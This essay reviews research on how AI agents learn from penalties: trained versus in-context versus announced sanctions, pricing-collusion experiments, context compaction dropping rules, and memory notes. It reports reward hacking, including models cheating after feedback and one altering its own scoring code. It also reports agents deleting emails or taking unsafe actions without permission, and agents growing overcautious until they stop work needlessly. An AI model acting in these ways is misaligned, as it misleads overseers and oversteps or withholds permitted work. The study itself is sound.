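Tran and Yu say that this model learned "to be deterred, not to deter." Whether it was deterred by the definitions of Gibbs and Nozick is still an open question. The restraint came from weight updates and continued after the punisher was gone. But nobody had told the model that the punisher was gone, and it could not find out without cutting its price, so it may still have expected retaliation. The withdrawal test could help settle this. If the prompt stated that the rival never reacts to prices, a deterred model would cut its price, while a model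 with a fixed habit would not.

In another set of runs, the training opponent was a cheater. It undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods, and only a costly price war would make it stop for a while. The model never learned to wage the price war, but it did learn to match the cuts. These are the results for one training run of each kind, with the trained model paired with its own copy:

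| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Price (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Profit compared with the competitive level | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Rival's response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain or loss from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| Training runs with this pattern | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

The prices and profits are almost the same, but only the model trained against a cheater would punish a price cut. Its enforcement is weak. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, and two of the four runs that enforced the cartel did so only narrowly.

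The matching model also does not seem to be making a threat. It copies the last price it sees, and most of the trained models also copied an unrelated price that the researchers added to the prompt. The matching model therefore probably does not meet Nozick's first condition, that someone aims to keep the other from acting. But undercutting it still loses money, so on the functional view its matching is equivalent to a sanction.

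Asking the models for their reasons would not have shown whether they retaliate, so the forced price cut was needed. Among untrained models setting prices, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and open models in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

The price war also shows that trained behavior can stay limited to situations like those in training. The model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn that it paid. When the researchers forced one in ten of its responses to be a price war and trained on the results, the model learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of those runs, however, it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

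These were small models in a simplified market, and the trained ones had at most 4 billion weights. A test with a single cut could also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cuts. But the method carries over to the purchasing agent. A researcher could copy its context after order 20, add the line about the auditor's departure to only one copy, and compare what the two copies do on order 21.

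### Which predictions have evidence

In the table below, "evidence" means that an experiment found agents behaving as the cell describes. "Prediction" means that the behavior follows from how such an agent works.

| Test | Gradient-shaped agent | In-context learner | Deterred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies because of an announcement, before any penalty | No (prediction) | No, it has to meet the penalty first (evidence from hidden obstacles) | Yes (evidence from stated fines, though obedience could explain some of it) |
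| Follows stated probability and size | No, it follows those it met in training (evidence for size) | No, it follows the results in its context (evidence from bandit tasks) | Yes (partial evidence, because probability and size rose together) |
| Resumes when the sanction is withdrawn | No (partial evidence from the pricing models, which nobody told) | Not until it tests the rule again (prediction) | Yes, at once (prediction) |
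| Changes when the penalty becomes worthless | No (prediction) | No, unless it reads the new value of the penalty (prediction) | Yes (prediction) |
| Avoids announced but unpunished acts | Only if training generalizes to them (partial evidence from the price wars) | Only if they resemble punished acts (prediction) | Yes (prediction) |

Most of the evidence is about how agents start to comply. These experiments did not test the predictions about withdrawn and worthless penalties, which best distinguish deterrence from obedience and habit.

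Real language models may fit more than one column, because training has shaped their weights, they read their context, and many can also work out an expected fine. Okamoto and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick complied in at least 90% of runs under the commanding rule, regardless of the information about enforcement in the prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast also complied under that rule, but under the neutral wording its compliance depended heavily on the fine, so the same model may be obedient under one wording and deterred under another.

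The in-context column has a further difficulty, which is that some language models respond only weakly to scores. They improve after reading their earlier attempts even when the scores are random. Such a model may not be learning from penalties in context, let alone be deterred by them.

### Whether the difference is only one of horizon

Someone might object that a meta-trained learner already anticipates penalties. The outer loop rewards it for its total over a whole trial, so it learns to give up a gain now if that avoids losses later. It complies on order 4 because its training favored networks that avoid the next deduction. On this account, a deterred agent differs only in looking further ahead or reacting more strongly.

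When a learner complies because a deduction raised its estimate of the risk, that is specific deterrence. A meta-trained agent can also respond to a stated number before it has incurred any cost, as the agents with a cost budget did. But nothing happens to those agents if they exceed the budget during use, so the number is a limit without any threat of punishment. The training horizon also matters, since only the models credited with later profits learned restraint in the pricing experiment.

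But training a model over a long horizon does not guarantee that it will look ahead when used. The pricing model whose training counted later profits kept charging high prices even when nobody would have punished a price cut. The policy it learned did not need to take the future into account.

A longer horizon can even make a learner less like a deterred agent, because a learner trained on long trials may skip the first approval to test the auditor. If the company announces that the auditor checks every order, a deterred agent complies from the first order, however many remain. The learner responds only to results, so it still skips the first approval. Training in which announcements predict penalties would bring it closer to the deterred agent.

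Experiments on how language models treat the end of a game give mixed evidence of foresight. In the shared-pot game studied by Teo, small Qwen 2.5 models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as they would if they were thinking about later rounds. But they did not contribute less when the prompt said that the current round was the last, even though the others would have no chance to respond. Their contributions also stayed flat or rose over the game, while people's fell. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working it out from their position in the game. However, Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models, many of them from other developers, in which cooperation collapsed in the last round, so some models may look ahead.

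The objection is also right that responsiveness to threat comes in degrees, but a single scale cannot capture them. Suppose three models all skip approvals 50% of the time when nobody mentions a penalty, and 10% of the time after a recorded deduction. After an announcement alone, the first still skips 50%, the second 30% and the third 10%. All three respond equally to a penalty they have received, but the announcement has no effect on the first, half the effect of a deduction on the second and the full effect on the third. Only the change after the announcement measures responsiveness to threat, and the withdrawal and refund tests would still have to show that the model was not simply obeying.

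## What penalties can achieve through context

If an agent learns from penalties recorded in its context but ignores announcements, those penalties can prevent later violations of a rule but not the first.

### The first violations

If the auditor detects every violation, the in-context learner with the Beta(1, 9) prior skips two approvals, loses 10 points each time and then complies. If the company starts 1,000 fresh instances, each with its own context, they skip 2,000 approvals in total before they all follow the rule. If the company announces beforehand that every missing approval brings a 10-point penalty, and the instances believe this and weigh it against the gain, they skip none.

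Weaker enforcement widens the gap. If the auditor detects three violations in ten, a believed announcement still prevents every violation, but the learners take much longer to comply because each undetected violation lowers their estimate of the risk. On a long enough task, they skip about 14 approvals each on average, or about 14,000 in total.

The damage from a violation depends on whether the company can undo it. A manager can review a toner order the next day. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls and settle support cases for people, where actions often cannot be reversed. If an agent calls someone who has asked not to hear from it, a penalty comes too late to help that person.

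Language models usually comply more readily than the Beta agent. Most of the models in the toner experiment followed a firmly worded rule even when the prompt mentioned no fine. The 2,000 violations result from letting agents discover a rule through its penalties, and a company can avoid many of them by stating the rule. Adding a penalty to the statement is risky, since a small, unlikely fine made several models comply less.

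### When the record disappears

When a new conversation starts empty, it has no record of earlier penalties, so the Beta agent returns to its prior and skips two more approvals. Bad examples lost most of their effect the same way in Vaid's coding experiments, where cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the conversation continued.

The record can also disappear partway through a task. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually exceeds the limit. The software that runs the agent then compacts the context by having a model replace the older text with a short summary.

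Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects a user's instructions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested deletions, with instructions from the user not to act without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. When the user prompted it to continue afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In a broader set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

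Company rules can also be lost through compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, then a long stretch of other work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while the rule was in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. Among the cases where a separate model judged whether the summary still contained the rule, the violation rate was 0% when it did and 38% when it did not.

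These experiments tested instructions rather than penalties, but a line such as "order 3, approval missing, 10 points deducted" is probably at least as easy to lose, because it describes a past event and the summaries are meant to keep what the current task needs. The text's position in the context also matters. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put rules in the system message, a block of standing instructions that this software did not compact. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. An agent would normally learn of a deduction in one of those two ways.

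Suppose the software compacts the purchasing agent's context after every ten orders and drops the deductions each time. The Beta agent then skips two approvals in every block of ten, for a total of 10 in fifty orders instead of 2. Chen found that copying a rule back into the context after every compaction brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens. Preserving everything the Beta agent had learned about the risk would take even fewer tokens, because its estimate depends only on how many violations it has committed and how many of them the auditor detected.

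Compaction had much less effect on rules that models learned in training. It raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points on average, but added only 6 points to violations of norms that many models follow without instructions, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

### Notes about past failures

Many agents also keep notes in files that the software loads into later conversations, so a penalty can affect an agent after the conversation in which it was received. But the notes usually contain a lesson that a model wrote about the failure, and the lesson may be wrong.

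Written lessons help on average. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave an agent three more attempts at each of 185 tasks it had failed. With lessons from its earlier attempts, the agent solved 18.9% of the tasks all three times, compared with 9.7% without them. When it corrected a mistake, the correction lasted through the third new attempt in 67.3% of cases with lessons and 42.9% without, so about a third of corrections still failed even with lessons.

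An agent can also keep making similar mistakes on new tasks. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes an AI system for education in Vietnam, reports on an agent that worked through 500 tasks while the system added lessons. The agent failed 142 tasks. Of those failures, 115 were followed by at least one similar failure, and 17 by twenty or more. A program judged which failures were similar. There was no comparison run without lessons, so the lessons may have prevented other failures that these counts leave out.

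A lesson can be wrong because a failed run comes with only one label. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label does not show which of the agent's many actions caused the failure, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess. Training has the same problem when penalties come late, but it averages over many episodes, while an agent may write a lesson after a single run.

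Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. In 52% of these cases, a language model judge attributed the failure to something in memory that the agent had followed, most often a wrong lesson. For example, according to one stored rule, a household task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the run that the rule came from contradicted this.

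To remedy this, the researchers linked each lesson to the full record of the run it came from. They instructed the agent to check that record in certain situations, such as when a lesson came from a failed run. The agent's average score across eight sets of tasks was 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without the records and 79.5 without memory. It failed 4.5% of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, down from 6.5% with the lessons alone. Running the agent again without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7% on those tasks, so these lessons prevented more failures than they caused.

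Mistakes can also spread through notes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added errors to the memory of a driving agent, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. Deleting the faulty note may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent acts on a wrong rule, the software records the run, and a model later derives the same rule from that record.

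They instead kept only the records and their outcomes. For each new task, a model could write guidance from the relevant records, including advice on what to avoid based on failed runs, and the software discarded the guidance afterwards. This design had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On ScienceWorld, with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the results were:

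| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 27.2% |
| Stored rules | 34.0% |
| Stored records | 43.8% |
| Stored records, with fresh guidance as needed | 52.6% |

This seems to conflict with the programming experiments by Kwon and colleagues, in which models copied their failed programs but not a written summary of what went wrong. Those records were attempts at the same problem, so copying one meant repeating the failure. Records of other tasks are less likely to contain an answer the agent could copy. In both cases, a model benefits from a description of a failure, but the description should stay open to revision.

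An agent's notes can also prolong a penalty's effect after the penalty has ended. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved a user's false claims in their notes. In one system, the false claims led to failures in 36.3% of later conversations on the same subject. Retracting the claims in conversation lowered this only to 33.6%, while editing the notes lowered it to 30.3%. If the purchasing agent has noted that the auditor checks approvals, announcing that the auditor has left may have little effect until someone changes the note.

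### Whether other instances learn

Instances learn from each other's penalties only if the company keeps a shared record that every instance reads before it acts. If 1,000 instances share a record and work one after another, the first skips two approvals, and the rest read about both penalties and comply, so the total falls from 2,000 violations to 2. But if all 1,000 start at the same moment, each places its first order without approval before the auditor has reported anything, so there are at least 1,000 violations.

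Sharing the record also spreads its flaws. If one department has a strict auditor and the others have none, the shared record makes every department's agent overestimate the risk. A wrong explanation of why the auditor deducted points also reaches every instance.

The company can also train the model on the records, which turns the penalties into gradient shaping. If it trains the model to imitate only the orders after the second penalty, the model learns to ask for approval without being penalized first. If it trains on complete histories, as in algorithm distillation, the model learns to skip two approvals and then comply. A thousand fresh instances would then skip 2,000 approvals again.

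### Learning what the grader penalizes

The purchasing agent can stop losing points by asking for approval, by splitting an order into two smaller ones that need no approval, or by skipping approval only on the kinds of order that the auditor rarely checks. An agent that learns only from its score has no reason to prefer asking for approval unless that earns more points.

An agent can learn quite a narrow lesson from a failure. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of agent errors, each pair made within one task. The agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. Some of this gap may arise because certain types of error are both frequent and easy to fix.

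Notes can also state a lesson too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting some test results, and the user replied that there was no need to check. The agent then saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a set of selected examples, agents with notes like this went straight to an unsafe action in all ten runs of each high-stakes task, but never did so without the notes. A note about a penalty could also be too broad, for instance if one deduction for a missing approval led the agent to seek approval for every email.

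Repeated feedback can also lead a model to game its task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks that they could score well on only by cheating. After a low score, the model had to reflect on how to improve and then try again, with its earlier attempts still in the context. GPT-4o-mini never used one particular way of cheating in 10,000 separate attempts without feedback, but it did in 2% of the runs with feedback. The more capable models found it more often, one of them in up to 97% of runs. The models could see from a low score that the honest answer had failed, and they used their reflections to work out what would score higher. Because honesty could not succeed on these tasks, the rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats on ordinary work.

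The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts, which moved the cheating from the context into the weights. The model then cheated on new tasks without any feedback. In two of three training runs, it also altered the code that calculated its own score, though very rarely. It never did so when trained on successful single attempts instead.

Newer models behave similarly in tests where they can win honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted detectable shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer. Three models played series of ten Wordle games with their earlier games kept in the context. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first cheated. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This suggests that a successful shortcut in the context encourages more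 cheating, though the models may have been more likely to cheat in some series from the start. Two other models never cheated in this setup.

Roth and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be punished for losing made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under more pressure. A threat to punish losing could not deter cheating and, if anything, gave the models a reason to cheat. A threat to punish cheating would be a better test of deterrence.

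Wrong feedback can mislead even a model that has no shortcut available. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their programs after seeing results from faulty tests, and even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong results. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that optimization can exploit an evaluator's mistakes whether it works through a model's weights, selection among its outputs or revisions to its standing prompt. Moving a penalty from training to the context therefore does not protect it from gaming.

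### Penalties and inaction

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* gives the clearest evidence of this in training. Like ORBIT, it compares several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the attempts fail, they all get a success reward of 0, so the model doesn't change. Penalties for specific errors still differ between attempts, so the model can learn from them.

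Suppose an agent fails a task in four attempts, making 3, 2, 1 and 0 errors. In the attempt with no errors, it gave up at the start. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the rewards are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the average is −1.5. Giving up scored 1.5 points above the average, so training makes it more likely.

Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to prove mathematical theorems in a language that a computer can check. They penalized every step that the checker rejected and gave no reward for a finished proof. The success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. When they added credit for useful steps, one run reached a perfect score and the other two still fell to about zero.

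On command-line tasks, adding a penalty for destructive commands to a reward for completing the task cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The penalty did not make the agent passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 without the penalty. Its success rate was around 10% with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about agents that usually succeed.

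Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments:

- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep a reward for the result, so that the agent has a reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with credit for the action that complies with the rule.
- Make sure the agent actually tries the compliant action during training, and that it cannot game the check.

Their experiments also show why the agent has to try the compliant action to learn it from rewards. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. It never tried this on its own, so none of the reward-based methods could teach it. After a single demonstration, it succeeded every time. A deduction has the same limitation in context, because it marks an action as wrong without showing the right one. A deduction is enough for the purchasing agent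 only because that agent already knows how to ask for approval.

The purchasing agent also has a reason to keep working, because every approved order earns 1 point. Without that point, placing an approved order and placing no order would both earn 0. If managers then sometimes refused requests, and each refusal deducted a point, the best strategy would be to order nothing.

Something similar to the collapse appears in context, but the evidence is weaker. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth its acceptance rate had fallen to about 50%, which is the rate we would expect from a model that could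 predict its own success perfectly. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its average profit stayed near zero.

Claude's profit rose because the penalties made it more cautious and it took fewer contracts. It did not get better at recognizing which contracts it could complete. It still accepted some, but each contract also offered a reward, so the experiment did not test penalties alone.

Other reports describe agents that did stop. In one example from *Sentry* (2026), three lessons from earlier failures stayed in a shopping agent's context throughout its task. The agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. *Sentry* proposes storing such lessons but showing them to the agent only when it has run into the corresponding problem.

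*Agon* (2026), an account of building an automated research system, describes agents that dropped an idea after one negative result. After several such failures, the part of the system that assigned work stopped to wait for an unnecessary human decision, and the team lost a night of computing time. *Agon* calls this learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated failures. These are the builders' observations, and the paper doesn't report how often the problem occurred. Warnings can have a similar effect without any failure. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that agents held back more often when a prompt warned of a risk than when it stated the same risk as a fact, though in only seven cases.

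These failures are easier to reverse than a collapse in training. A model that has learned in training to do nothing needs more training, but an agent that has become too cautious in context may recover if someone clears the record or restates the goal. The agent's caution also doesn't affect its other copies.

### The three routes compared

| | Training on penalties | Penalties recorded in context | Announced penalties |
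|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Works from the first order in use, but takes many violations in training | Works only after a violation by the agent or one whose record it reads | Can prevent the first violation |
| Duration | Lasts until further training | Lasts as long as the record, or longer if the agent keeps notes | Lasts while the agent has the announcement in its context and believes it |
| Reach | Every instance with the new weights | Every instance that reads the record | Every instance that reads the announcement |
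| What the agent learns | A habit that fits the penalties in training | Which actions lost points, and roughly how often | The stated risk, without needing experience |
| Main failure | Inaction or gaming, in every copy | Repeating the failure, or avoiding only the detection | Disbelief, or treating the fine as a price |

Training suits rules that apply everywhere and that an agent should never break once deployed, such as a ban on revealing personal data. The company needs a setting where violations during training do no harm, like a simulator, and a reward for doing the job properly. Training is a poor way to teach a rule that differs between departments or changes every few months.

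Announcements suit serious rules that are specific to one company, such as the approval rule, provided the agent can weigh a stated penalty and has reason to believe it. The company can put the announcement in the part of the context that the software does not compact, and withdraw it by changing the text.

Recorded penalties suit details that nobody knew in advance, where a first mistake does little harm and can be reversed. A purchasing agent might learn this way that one supplier rejects orders without a department code. The record should describe the error and the correct action, not just show a deduction. Recorded penalties can also correct an agent that missed or misread the announcement of the approval rule, but they cannot replace the announcement unless the company can tolerate the first violations.
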